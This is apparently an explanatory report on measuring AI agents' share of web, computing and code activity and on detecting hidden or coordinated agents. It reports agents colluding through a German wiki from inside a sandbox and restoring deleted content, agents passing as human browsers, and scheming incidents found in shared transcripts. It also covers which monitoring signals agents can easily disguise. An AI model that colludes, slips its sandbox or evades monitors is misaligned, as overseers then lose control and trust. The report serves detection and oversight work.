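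The Wikimedia Foundation had the opposite problem in 2025, when the bots changed but its classifier stayed the same. In May, Brazil appeared to have 1.5 billion page views by people, up from 275 million a year earlier. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025), the staff's public record of the problem, reports that the classifier accepted any visitor with fewer than ten page views in a set period as a person before checking how fast the visitor opened the pages. These bots used many addresses and browser descriptions, so each apparent visitor made only a short burst of requests.

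The staff found the bots by looking at what the addresses did together. The bots were following every link on a page, including links to "diffs", which compare two versions of an article and are seldom opened by ordinary readers. The new test flagged several apparent visitors requesting diffs of the same article within a short time, much as the rule for co-action episodes flags several agents acting on one target. It removed about 85 per cent of the supposed human traffic in a sample from the peak in May, but only 3 to 4 per cent in a sample from April. The traffic removed from the April sample could be from bots that the old filter had always missed or from real readers, and the staff ran further checks for false positives before using the test.

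Human visits to Wikipedia had seemed to be holding steady, but revised figures showed a fall of about 8 per cent, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025).

### What a change in share can reveal

A change that passes these checks can show that machines have begun to use a site differently. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that, between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, visits to TollBit's publishers by training crawlers fell by about 15 per cent, while visits by bots that fetch material for AI answers rose by about 33 per cent. This suggests that more of the AI traffic was used to answer people's questions, which a rise in the total alone would not show.

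The share for one kind of page can be even more informative. In 2025, 77 per cent of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security saw went to product and search pages and only 2.3 per cent to checkouts. If the checkout figure at one shop jumped to 20 per cent, it would mean that agents there had moved from browsing to buying or that someone had started testing stolen cards. The owner could check declined payments to find out which.

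A rising machine share is not evidence of coordination. If a million people each install a shopping agent this month, machine share goes up even if the agents have no contact with each other. It also goes up if machine traffic stays the same and human traffic falls. For example, if a site gets 50 machine visits and its human visits fall from 100 to 80, machine share rises from 33 to 38 per cent.

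Coordination can also leave the machine share almost unchanged. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (Petrillo and Müller, 2025) puts page views on the foundation's sites at about 25 billion a month, or 830 million a day. If one operator directed 10,000 agents to read 100 pages each in a day, their million views would be about 0.12 per cent of that day's total. The agents would be much easier to find in a service graph, or in a list of articles with unusual traffic, than in the machine share.

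### Agents counted as people

Many classifiers begin with the user-agent string, a line of text in which a visitor's software identifies itself. Anyone can write anything there. TechnologyChecker found that 78.6 per cent of bot traffic claimed to come from the Chrome browser, compared with 68.3 per cent of human traffic. AI agents that claim to be Chrome reduce the count of AI bots. Other requests inflate it by falsely claiming to come from well-known AI bots, probably because site owners often let those bots through. HUMAN Security reports that many requests in the name of ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity did not come from those companies' computers.

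Agentic browsers are especially hard to classify. Products such as ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet put an agent inside an ordinary browser, where it can share its user's window and home connection. A person might log in to a shop, ask the agent to find a cheaper pair of shoes and then make the payment themselves. The shop's log would show one visit by one customer, and it would be wrong to label the whole visit either human or machine. Cryptographic signatures on agents' requests would help identify agents whose operators use them, but an operator that wants its agent to pass for a person has no reason to sign.

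An agent that passes for a person distorts the ratio twice, because it is left out of the machine count and added to the human count. If just one of every 31 visits that TollBit counted as human came from a disguised AI bot, there were two AI visits for every 30 human ones, or one for every 15, instead of one for every 31.

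## Machine share of computing, electricity and software work

A website can count the requests it receives, but much of an agent's use of computing and electricity is harder to observe because its operator, its inference provider and the data centre that houses the provider's computers each have only part of the record. Public code is easier to count, but an agent can contribute to it without being credited.

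| Resource | Agents' use | Total | Who could measure both | Best public figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Electricity that runs agents' requests | Electricity that all data centres use | Inference providers together with data-centre operators | Total only, 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 |
| Computing | Tokens that agents send and receive | Tokens that all users send and receive | Each inference provider, for its own customers | No comprehensive count |
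| Public code | Agents' commits or pull requests | All public commits or pull requests | GitHub, for agents that declare themselves | About 5% of commits, 18 to 33% of pull requests in 2026 |

(A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project.)

### Electricity

The most widely used electricity figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA reports that data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more. It estimates that all data centres accounted for 1.5 per cent of world electricity demand in 2025 and expects their share to reach about 3 per cent by 2030.

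These figures are for whole buildings. An AI-focused data centre may train a new model while it answers students' questions and runs thousands of agents, and its electricity meter doesn't separate these uses. The newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, quotes the agency as saying that AI's energy use has shifted "decisively from training to inference". Inference means running models that are already trained, but that includes chatbots and video generators as well as agents.

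Estimating agents' share of AI electricity use requires knowing how many tasks of each kind AI systems perform and how much energy each takes. The IEA notes that there are no comprehensive statistics on how much people use AI, and that tasks such as video generation and agentic work can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. That range is too wide for a useful estimate. If one task in 1,000 were an agent's and the rest were simple text questions, agents would use 9 per cent of the electricity at 100 times the energy per task, and 50 per cent at 1,000 times. The energy needed for a given AI task has also been falling at least tenfold each year, so any estimate goes out of date quickly.

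### Computing

An inference provider knows how many tokens each customer uses, so it could calculate a machine share more easily than an electricity company could. The result would depend heavily on the unit. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, explain that a coding agent sends its model the record of its work so far at each step, so its requests keep getting longer. Suppose an agent's first request has 2,000 tokens and each of the next 29 has 1,000 more than the one before. Meanwhile, 100 people each ask a chatbot one question of 500 tokens:

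| Unit | Agent | People | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Requests | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Tokens sent | 495,000 | 50,000 | 91% |

The agent's share of spending would probably be below 91 per cent, because many providers charge less for text they have just processed.

Some of the best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many inference providers. *State of AI* (2026) analyses over 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and reports a rise in agentic use. The researchers used metadata and did not read the requests themselves. The metadata included the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether the request used tools, according to Buteau's *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*.

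Tool use is a reasonable sign of an agent, but it is weak evidence that no person is present. A chatbot may search the web while a person waits for the answer, and an unattended agent may make the same search. The data also record whether a customer cancelled an answer or received it piece by piece as the model wrote it. Both suggest that a person was reading, though software can do either. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusual, since people who use the ChatGPT app do not go through a routing service.

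### Public code

Researchers have counted declared coding agents, those that sign their work, in several ways. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* presents Paul Kinlan's figures for all public commits on GitHub. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,226 established projects and excludes ordinary bots. The research firm Amplifying samples recent pull requests for its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) and *Agent Trends* (2026). Robbes and colleagues looked for any trace of an agent in 128,018 projects, while Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* covers only pull requests opened by bot accounts.

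| Source | Share | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conffab | About 5% | All public commits | One week in March 2026 |
| Horikawa and colleagues | 6% | Commits in established projects | June 2025 to August 2026 |
| Amplifying | 21% | 600 public pull requests | August 2026 |
| Amplifying | 32.5% | Sampled public pull requests | To 27 September 2026 |
| Amplifying | 17.8% | 1,990 public pull requests | Late November 2026 |
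| Robbes and colleagues | 22 to 29% | Projects with any agent use | February 2026 |
| Star History | 9 to 10% | Pull requests opened by bots | Undated |

The share of commits also depends on how often an agent saves its work. Replit's agent commits after every prompt, so it can add many commits without doing more work than an agent that commits once at the end. Amplifying divides each agent's commits by its pull requests and gets 1.2 for Google's Jules and 45.1 for Claude Code. Many of Claude Code's commits never belonged to a pull request, so its ratio should not be read as the number of commits in a typical task.

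The share of pull requests reported by Amplifying fell from 32.5 to 17.8 per cent in about two months. If the November sample were random, its margin of error would be less than two percentage points, too small to explain the drop. But the sample came from only two short periods, so a few busy accounts could have strongly affected the result. Amplifying's weekly count of Claude Code's pull requests rose from 1.6 to 1.9 million between late October and late November, so a real fall in the share would require a very large increase in other pull requests.

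Some of the counts of individual agents also look wrong. Between those two months, Jules fell from 27,021 pull requests a week to 9, and GitHub's Copilot agent fell from 12,966 to 170. The markers used to recognise both agents probably stopped working, since the agents belong to competing companies and nearly vanished together, though Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real. The two agents made up only about 2 per cent of the agent pull requests Amplifying tracked, so broken markers for them would explain little of the fall in the overall share.

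Even the total number of commits is uncertain. Kinlan's figure of 27.7 million public commits in one week of autumn 2025 implies about 119 million a month, whereas GitHub's *Octoverse* reports a record of nearly 100 million in August. The shares in the table all exclude private work, and according to Heise's *GitHub*, around 82 per cent of repositories on GitHub are private.

### Agents that do not sign their work

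Counts of agents' commits are too low because some use is undeclared, and the size of the error depends on where researchers look. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to autumn 2025. A search for the agent's own account found only 28,154 of them (3.3 per cent). Most of the others had a signature in the commit message.

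Khosravani and Mockus also compared their results with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by agents. OpenAI's Codex had the most pull requests but almost no identifiable commits. Claude Code had few pull requests but many identifiable commits, and a count based on pull requests missed 79 per cent of the adopters found through its commits. Their own archive is also incomplete. The April 2026 edition contains 886,122 Claude Code commits in total, about a third of the number Kinlan counted in a single week that March.

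Changes in software settings can create false trends. Horikawa and colleagues report that Visual Studio Code, a code editor, changed its default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases. According to Amplifying, the coding tool Cursor signed almost no commits before February 2026 and then about a million a month. A graph of declared work would show a surge that month even if Cursor's users had not changed how they worked.

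Robbes and colleagues tried to estimate how many projects hide their use of agents. They found 15,467 projects with files that configure an agent, or with settings that keep such files private. Only 61 per cent of these also had commits or pull requests that showed an agent's involvement. Among the other 112,551 projects, 12,951 had such traces. If 61 per cent of the projects that use agents in this group also left traces, about 21,220 projects in the group use agents (12,951/0.61). Adding the first group gives 36,687 projects, or 28.7 per cent of the total, compared with 22.2 per cent found directly.

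The researchers call this a very rough approximation. Owners who leave out the configuration files may also be more likely to turn off signatures, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate is also a share of projects, so a project with one agent commit counts as much as one where agents do nearly all the work.

Software that looks for unsigned agent commits does not solve the problem. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from known agent commits and tested whether detectors could still identify them. Agents made 5.9 per cent of the commits in the test. The detector with the highest precision found about half of these, but only 33 per cent of the commits it flagged were known to be agents'. Out of 10,000 commits, 590 of them by agents, it would flag about 880, and about 290 of those would be known agent commits.

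Most of the evidence came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical project, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. Some apparent false alarms may have been correct detections, because the researchers had to label any commit without a recognised signature as human.

Signatures can also exaggerate how much work agents do. If an agent fixes one line of a commit and a person writes the other 200, a co-author line may cause the whole commit to be counted as the agent's. The declared share is therefore a minimum for the share of commits that agents helped with, but not necessarily for the share of code they wrote.

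### Eleven agents and one instruction

Suppose a programmer uses 1 million tokens in conversations with a chatbot during the day. At 11 p.m. she tells an agent to fix every open bug in her project and goes to bed. The agent uses 1 million tokens itself and starts ten further agents, which use 800,000 each. The total for the day is 10 million tokens, but the machine share could be almost anything:

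| Tokens count as machine use if | Machine tokens | Machine share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sent the request | 9 million | 90% |
| No person had given an instruction in the past hour | 8.5 million | 85% |
| The agent that sent the request was started by another agent | 8 million | 80% |
| No person gave the original instruction | 0 | 0% |

The second row assumes that the agents used 500,000 tokens before midnight.

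The first rule suits a provider that wants to know how much computing power agents need. The second is better for measuring how much work goes on without supervision. The last rule helps establish who is responsible, but it would not reveal that agents were multiplying. If each of the ten agents started ten more of the same size, the day's total would rise to 90 million tokens. The share would rise from 80 to 98 per cent under the third rule but stay at zero under the last.

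To apply all four rules, a provider would need to know which person or agent started each agent and when a person last gave an instruction. It may know neither, because all eleven agents can use the same account. The operator's software could record both, but if the first agent's log includes the tokens of the ten it started, adding up all eleven logs counts those tokens twice and gives 17 million instead of 9 million. The same rules could divide up electricity or commits if someone could trace them to individual agents.

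### Consumption that nobody can explain

A high machine share is not alarming if customers have asked for the work and are paying for it. A better warning sign is consumption that rises without a matching customer, bill or output. A provider could look for it by calculating

unexplained use = measured use − customers' use − declared internal use − known overhead

Suppose a provider's chips run for a total of 100,000 hours in a day. Customers account for 82,000 of these hours, the provider's own research for 14,000, and tests and failed jobs for 3,000. This leaves 1,000 hours unexplained. If the remainder is normally between 500 and 1,500, a rise to 4,000 deserves investigation, even if total use is no higher than usual. A small group of agents using 100 hours a day would not stand out, because its use would be lost within the normal variation.

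What is missing affects both the likely explanations and the records needed to check them:

| What is missing | Ordinary explanation | More worrying explanation | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | A mislabelled test | An agent running jobs without permission | Chip use, and a list of jobs with their owners |
| A bill | A free trial or late invoice | Someone bypassing the billing system | Use by account, and invoices |
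| Any output | An agent stuck in a loop | A stolen password or access key | The customer's bill, tasks and finished work |

Bollinger and colleagues also suggest checking for billing anomalies and unusual purchases of computing power, to supplement network traffic monitoring. They have not validated their methods on real cases of AI systems escaping human control, because nobody has confirmed any. Ordinary causes of these anomalies are likely to be much more common than escapes. For example, a new model that reasons for longer may double a customer's token use without producing any more finished work.

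National electricity figures are far too coarse for detecting a hidden group of agents. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts. A hidden group using 1,000 chips that each drew a kilowatt would add about 0.002 per cent. A meter at one data centre would be more sensitive, but the IEA reports that the load at AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. Efficiency improvements could also let agents do far more work without using more electricity.

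The provider's records can also balance when something is wrong. If an agent runs on a stolen access key, the provider bills the key's owner, so the amount of unexplained use does not rise. The owner would have to notice that it was paying for work it had never requested. An agent that runs on its operator's own computers does not appear in the provider's records, and a higher electricity bill may be the only sign of its consumption.

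## When a pattern shows coordination

A dense cluster in a service graph, a burst of comments, a shared mistake or a rise in unexplained computing can make an observer suspect that agents are working together. To justify doing something about it, the observer has to argue in four steps:

1. The agents' behaviour is more alike than the null model allows.
2. No common cause explains the likeness.
3. So the agents are coordinated.
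4. The coordination is harmful or unauthorised.

A recent case offers a rare chance to test this argument against a largely known answer. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models doing web research began using a small German-language wiki as a message board, where they passed each other answers to timed research questions. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, reports roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names over six weeks, while Fortune (2026) puts the period at about two months. Independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective found the posts and published the data, and the messages leave little doubt that the agents communicated.

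### More alike than chance allows

The null model in the first step may be wrong, and Murtuza's first attempt shows how easily this happens. The test counted how many pairs of edits made to the same page at about the same time came from two different agents. It then shuffled the agents' names many times to see what count chance would produce. The result looked highly significant, with a probability of about 0.0005. But the program had already discarded every pair in which one agent made both edits, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents and no shuffle could produce a higher count. Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the count equaled the total number of pairs.

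In the corrected test, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs, or 88.6 per cent, came from different agents. This was significantly fewer than in the shuffles, because agents tended to make several edits to a page in one sitting. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that the agents mostly worked alone.

The corrected test could hardly have come out any other way, because if 606 equally active agents made the edits, random names would differ in more than 99.8 per cent of pairs, leaving almost no room for the actual figure to be higher. Murtuza also warns that the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination.

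The best reply to the objection is to try the test on populations where the answer is known. It should detect coordination among agents that coordinate but not among agents that act independently. Murtuza's first test would have reported coordination among independent agents, and the corrected one missed it among agents that were plainly exchanging messages.

The text of the posts was much better evidence. A first search, for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply", matched only 33 edits. After reading a sample of posts, Murtuza searched for the agents' own vocabulary, such as "relay" and "cohort", which matched 4,320 of 13,692 edits (31.6 per cent).

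### Conditional independence

The second step is a claim about conditional independence. Two agents are conditionally independent if, once the observer accounts for everything they share, knowing what one did is no help in predicting the other. If C stands for the shared conditions, such as the model, schedule, feed and news, then

P(A and B both act | C) = P(A acts | C) × P(B acts | C)

If the agents still act together more often than this, something outside C connects them. It may be coordination or a cause the observer did not measure.

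Suppose two agents each comment on a company on 60 per cent of the days when it is in the news. If they acted independently on those days, both would comment on 36 per cent of them, but the observer finds that both comment on 45 per cent. As with easy and hard tasks, a difference the observer hasn't accounted for, here the size of the story, could produce the excess without any contact between the agents. If big and small stories were equally common, and each agent independently commented on 90 per cent of the big ones and 30 per cent of the small ones, both would comment on 45 per cent of the days.

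Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both who is connected to whom and how they behave, observation alone cannot separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions. In their example, Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian follows. Ian may have copied Joey, they may have become friends because both love danger, or the bridge may be collapsing. Apparent influence that runs only one way, from a person to their followers, doesn't resolve the problem, because the paper's simulation produced that pattern with no influence at all.

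According to Shalizi and Thomas, an observer could separate influence from similarity by recording every trait that affects behaviour, or every trait that affects who connects to whom. For people, the list of possible hidden traits is practically endless. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that collecting enough of them is very expensive and that existing social network data are unlikely to include them. Agents may be easier, because much of what makes two agents alike is written in their configuration files. An operator could come fairly close to a full record for its own agents, but an outsider usually doesn't even know which model they run on.

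An outsider can still compare a suspected pair of agents with a third. Shalizi and Thomas mention a method that estimates hidden similarity from a third person who resembles the first but cannot have influenced the first. The third agent might have the same apparent schedule and interests but be active on a site that the first agent cannot read. If it resembles the first agent as closely as the suspected partner does, there is little reason to suspect contact.

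Accounting for even one known cause can greatly reduce the amount of activity that looks coordinated. When Mukherjee and colleagues excluded activity linked to Moltbook's own maintenance accounts, the number of apparently coordinated posts in their comparison fell from 5,479 to 2,375.

An observer can also correct for too much. An operator may give all its agents the same model and timer, so correcting for both discards some of the evidence that they share an operator. Copying can also look like a shared trait. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, people picked one of two colours at random and then repeatedly copied their neighbours. One colour became associated with one type of person, though type had no effect on anyone's choice. Similarly, if agents on one model mostly read each other's posts and pick up a habit, an observer might wrongly attribute the habit to the model.

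A common operator is a common cause in the statistical sense. In the second step, the observer therefore has to rule out common causes other than an operator's direction, and no formula can identify which kind produced the pattern.

### Testing by intervention

An intervention can test for influence without a complete list of what the agents share. In the bridge example, Ian's parents could hold Joey back. If Ian was copying Joey, he would then be less likely to jump, but if the bridge was collapsing, he would jump anyway.

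Suppose a platform suspects that agent B acts on messages from agent A. It delays A's messages by an hour on 50 days chosen at random out of 100. On the other 50 days, B acts within five minutes of A sending a message 30 times. If B does so 28 times on the delayed days, it is probably responding to something else, such as a timer. If it does so only five times, B almost certainly depends on the messages, because a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a million trials. Choosing the days at random makes it unlikely that the busy news days all fall into one group.

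The platform could also change what some agents see. If it leaves a post out of the feeds of a random half of a suspected group and those agents comment on it anyway, something other than the feed led them there. A website owner can run a smaller version of this experiment, for example by showing each agent a different discount code. If 40 agents try to use a code that the site showed to only one of them, either the code was passed on or the agents have the same operator.

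When nobody randomises the change, the result is harder to interpret. On the German wiki, a volunteer moderator spent weeks deleting the agents' pages. Murtuza found that pages averaged about 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, and took this as a sign that deletion suppressed activity. But a moderator fighting spam will tend to delete pages that agents have just edited, so the week before would be unusually busy even if deletion had no effect.

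Operators can run some interventions on old records. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) reruns an agent's logged prompt after rewording a message without changing its meaning, and checks whether the intended recipient reacts more than an uninvolved agent would. In simulated markets, the difference was large when two agents had a private code and close to zero when they did not. The method needs prompts that outside observers don't have, and it cannot detect agents that collude only because they have the same incentives.

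Delaying messages can miss coordination in a similar way. If an operator gave all its agents a plan in advance, there is no message to delay, and they will look like agents that happen to have the same timer. Delays also inconvenience honest users, so a platform needs some grounds for suspicion before it delays messages.

### From dependence to harm

Agents can influence each other without communicating or having a common operator. Murtuza cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs settled on collusive prices even though they couldn't send each other messages. If coordination means communication or common direction, these programs raised prices for their customers without coordinating.

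*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) instead treats coordination as possible without communication, and defines collusion as coordination that involves communication and leaves outsiders worse off. But it counts observing another agent's past actions as communication, and its working test does not require that communication caused the harm. A broad reading could therefore cover any agents that use the same forum and happen to harm someone.

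A cautious observer treats the pattern as a reason to look for a connection between the agents, such as a message, a file that one agent wrote and another read, or an account that pays for both. If most of the likely channels are private, failing to find a connection is only weak evidence against coordination.

Coordinated agents may also be doing nothing wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues note that fan communities can look much like manipulation campaigns, and a travel company may legitimately divide a hotel search among five agents. To show that coordination is harmful or unauthorised, an observer needs to identify a victim or a broken rule.

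Both were fairly clear on the wiki. The agents ran in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop them from writing to the open internet. Murtuza also found 62 cases in which agents, using 53 different names, restored content that the moderator had deleted. This evidence comes from what the agents' developers intended and what the site's moderator plainly did not want, so it doesn't depend on how similar the agents were.

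### How many alarms are right

If harmful clusters are rare, even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 clusters of agents is harmful, and a detector flags 90 per cent of harmful clusters and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 clusters, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of the 1,089 flagged clusters, about 8 per cent would be harmful.

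Odds make it easier to combine several signals. The odds that a cluster is harmful start at 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies them by its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, here 90, which gives 90 to 999. A second, independent alarm of the same strength multiplies them by 90 again, which gives 8,100 to 999, or a probability of about 89 per cent. However, requiring both alarms catches only 81 of the 100 harmful clusters.

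This improvement depends on the alarms making their mistakes independently. Suppose one alarm detects comments posted at the same moment and the other detects similar wording. A news story can cause both, so a harmless cluster that triggers one is likely to trigger the other. The table assumes that both alarms go off for 81 harmful clusters throughout:

| Share of the first alarm's 999 mistakes that the second repeats | Harmless clusters flagged by both | Flagged clusters that are harmful |
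|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 89% |
| 10% | 100 | 45% |
| 50% | 500 | 14% |
| 100% | 999 | 7.5% |

In the last row, the second alarm makes the results slightly worse, because it loses nine harmful clusters and removes no mistakes. An observer should therefore look for signals with different innocent explanations. News could explain why ten accounts comment at the same time, but it would not explain why all ten ask for payment to the same address.

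The chance that an alarm is right depends heavily on the base rate of harmful clusters. If 1 in 100 clusters were harmful, a single alarm would be right 48 per cent of the time, but if 1 in 10,000 were, it would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. An observer can estimate the base rate by investigating randomly chosen clusters, but this takes a lot of work. Even if an investigation of 1,000 clusters found no harmful ones, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, and about 21 per cent of alarms would then be right.

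Whether 8 per cent is good enough depends on what the observer does next. It may be worth reading the posts of 1,089 clusters to find 90 harmful ones, but suspending all 1,089 would punish 999 that had done nothing wrong.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, where the collapse began. They had the transactions of more than 15,000 accounts. Because traders in this market had no formal roles, the researchers classified accounts only by how much they traded and what positions they held. They classed accounts as intermediaries if they bought and sold all day but never held much, and called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders.

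At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it would sell faster when others traded more. High-frequency traders bought at first, but their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. Shortly before the exchange paused trading, they quickly sold about 2,000, and the price fell further.

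A null model of independent traders would be badly wrong here. Over the previous three days, about 15 High Frequency Traders had accounted for 34 per cent of trading volume, and their combined position tended to rise and fall with the price within the same second. But comparing these traders with their own past behaviour would not have revealed anything unusual, because the relationship between their trading and the price did not change when prices fell. That relationship did change for the slower intermediaries. The researchers published only group totals, for confidentiality, so their results do not show how alike the individual accounts were.

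Many traders also had a common trigger. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites the official finding that most participants' trading stopped automatically when the sudden price change reached their risk limits. Such a mass withdrawal could look planned even though each trader could have acted on the price alone.

The common trigger is only a partial explanation, because each trade also moved the price that other traders were watching. The traders therefore influenced each other, and some dependence would remain even after an observer accounted for all the outside news. The argument fails at the third step because the trading records contain no evidence of an agreement. They can't rule one out either, because they don't include messages between traders, and a footnote mentions an unspecified "commonality" across certain accounts, which might mean that some had the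 same owner. Kirilenko and colleagues avoid drawing causal conclusions from how positions and prices moved together, because each affects the other. In an earlier, 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that High Frequency Traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

Even so, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The E-mini's price stabilised after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The rule that triggered the pause depended only on how far prices were about to move, so the exchange did not need to know whether anyone had coordinated. A platform could likewise slow all activity on a post or service that is being overwhelmed, and investigate the agents afterwards.

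### When agents adapt to being watched

A group that knows someone is looking for it may change its behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues assume an adversary that does not know exactly how a platform detects coordination but can see which posts the platform removes. The adversary may adjust its timing, size and targets in response, and it can learn something about the detection method from each visible removal.

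An account's name, its writing style and the exact minute it acts are usually easy to disguise because they have little to do with the task, which is why the experts that Bollinger and colleagues interviewed put little trust in timing. Other signals are hard to disguise because the task itself produces them. An agent that relies on a large cloud model has to contact an inference provider whenever it needs the model to reason, so Bollinger and colleagues rate traffic to providers as highly valuable for detection. This traffic would be less useful if capable models became easy to run on an operator's own machines. Similarly, agents that promote a post have to act on it, and a fraud has to deliver the money to someone.

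A group that disguises its coordination also loses some of the benefits of working together. If its agents communicate less often, they make more decisions on outdated information, and if they avoid acting together, they cannot create a sudden surge of attention. Using more accounts adds expense and chances for a mistake. An alarm that a group can avoid may therefore still be useful if avoiding it makes the group slower or smaller.

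Disguise makes the alarm less accurate because it hides harmful clusters while harmless agents keep setting it off. If disguise halves the detection rate in the earlier example, the alarm catches 45 harmful clusters instead of 90 but still raises 999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are correct falls from 8 to 4 per cent. If a site starts blocking agents that post at regular intervals, many honest operators may also make their agents' timing less regular just to stay online, and the signal would lose its value even for detecting groups that never tried to hide.

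An observer who investigates only the clusters that trigger an alarm will not notice this decline, because a group that has learned to avoid the alarm is never investigated. The observer also needs to investigate a random sample of the clusters that did not trigger it. This takes even more work than estimating the original base rate. If the alarm catches only 45 of the 100 harmful clusters, the other 55 are scattered among almost 99,000 that did not trigger it, so the observer would have to check about 1,800 of these to find one that is harmful.

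## Who holds the data and how it could be collected

An observer who wants to investigate a cluster of agents first has to get the records, which belong to many different parties. Each vantage point supports some measurements and misses others:

| Vantage point | What it records | What it helps measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Address, time, page and outcome of each request, and any login | Timing, failures and machine share on its own pages | The same agent elsewhere, and agents that its classifier mistakes for people |
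| Content-delivery network | Much the same, for every site it serves | Service graph and machine share across those sites | Other sites, and the model an agent uses |
| Platform, such as Moltbook | Accounts, posts, replies, and what the feed displayed | Message graph and synchrony | The model, and the operator's instructions |
| Inference provider | Customer, model, time and tokens, and the text if it keeps it | Shared models, and machine share of computing | Local models, rival providers, and steps taken without the model |
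| Cloud host | Customer, machines rented, and their computing and network use | Machine share of computing, and an agent's spread to new machines | The purpose of a program, and computers elsewhere |
| Payment ledger | Addresses, amounts and times | Payment graph | Who controls an address, and payments by card |
| Public repository | Author, time and content of each change, and any agent's signature | Machine share of code, and shared projects | Private code, and agents that do not sign |

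A content-delivery network, which delivers web pages for many site owners, comes closest to having a full service graph. An inference provider can tell whether two agents run on the same model, which a content-delivery network can't. Suppose a content-delivery network finds 200 agents that all use the same ten obscure sites. If an inference provider could confirm that 190 of them belong to one customer, a common operator would explain most of the pattern. But the two companies would have trouble even specifying which agents they meant, because the content-delivery network identifies agents by network address and the inference provider identifies them by customer account.

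### Twelve traces and three tiers of access

Bollinger and colleagues carried out their study for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and published it in June 2026. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security and investigation from public sources. Besides its value for detection, they rated how feasible each of their twelve kinds of evidence, or traces, is to monitor:

| Value for detection | High feasibility | Medium feasibility | Low feasibility |
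|---|---|---|---|
| High | Transcripts that users share; work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | Traffic to inference providers; plausible excuses that hide what a system is doing | Unexpected connections or copies on other servers |
| Medium | Purchasing and budget records; public code and leaked keys; incident databases | Suppliers' security records; habits such as favoured domain names; odd chains of decisions | None |
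| Low | None | Activity at a non-human pace | None |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measured detection rates. The two traces with the best ratings come mainly from what agents write and produce, rather than from where they go or when. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched more than 183,000 transcripts shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 698 credible incidents of scheming. This is good evidence that such a search is practical. The count is a poor guide to how often agents scheme, because people are more likely to share a strange conversation than a dull one.

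The study also sorts traces into three tiers by the access they require. Anyone can collect open traces, such as public code. Semi-open traces require a position on a network or platform. Closed traces, such as a provider's logs, are the most informative, but they require internal access, a legal order or physical access to the machine.

How an operator deploys its agent also affects what outsiders can see. If a company runs the agent in its own cloud account, outsiders see almost nothing unless someone leaves a dashboard or log file exposed. If the agent is part of a software product, the vendor can compare its behaviour across hundreds of clients, but each client sees only its own records. If forty clients had the same fault on the same day, only the vendor would know that the failures were correlated. A hybrid agent, like the one that booked the Lisbon trip, sends network traffic to an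 inference provider at every step. Outsiders can see almost nothing of an agent that runs entirely on local hardware.

### Traffic to inference providers

Bollinger and colleagues describe traffic to inference providers as currently the most reliable detection point. They argue that the strongest models need too much hardware for most operators, so only a few companies run them. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, said that running such a model takes at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, and 72 or more for some models.

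The evidence for this claim is weaker than its prominence in the study suggests. The phrase "the single most reliable detection strategy available today" comes from that one interviewee, and the chapter on infrastructure draws on only four interviews. The researchers' table rates the method's feasibility as medium. They also concede that legitimate developers now send these providers so much traffic that volume alone is not a reliable signal, and only unusual scale or timing stands out.

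If 500 programmers in an office each use a coding agent that makes 200 requests a day, an unauthorised agent that makes 300 a day would raise the office's total by 0.3 per cent. Encryption would hide the content of those requests from anyone watching the network, who would see only their destination, size and time.

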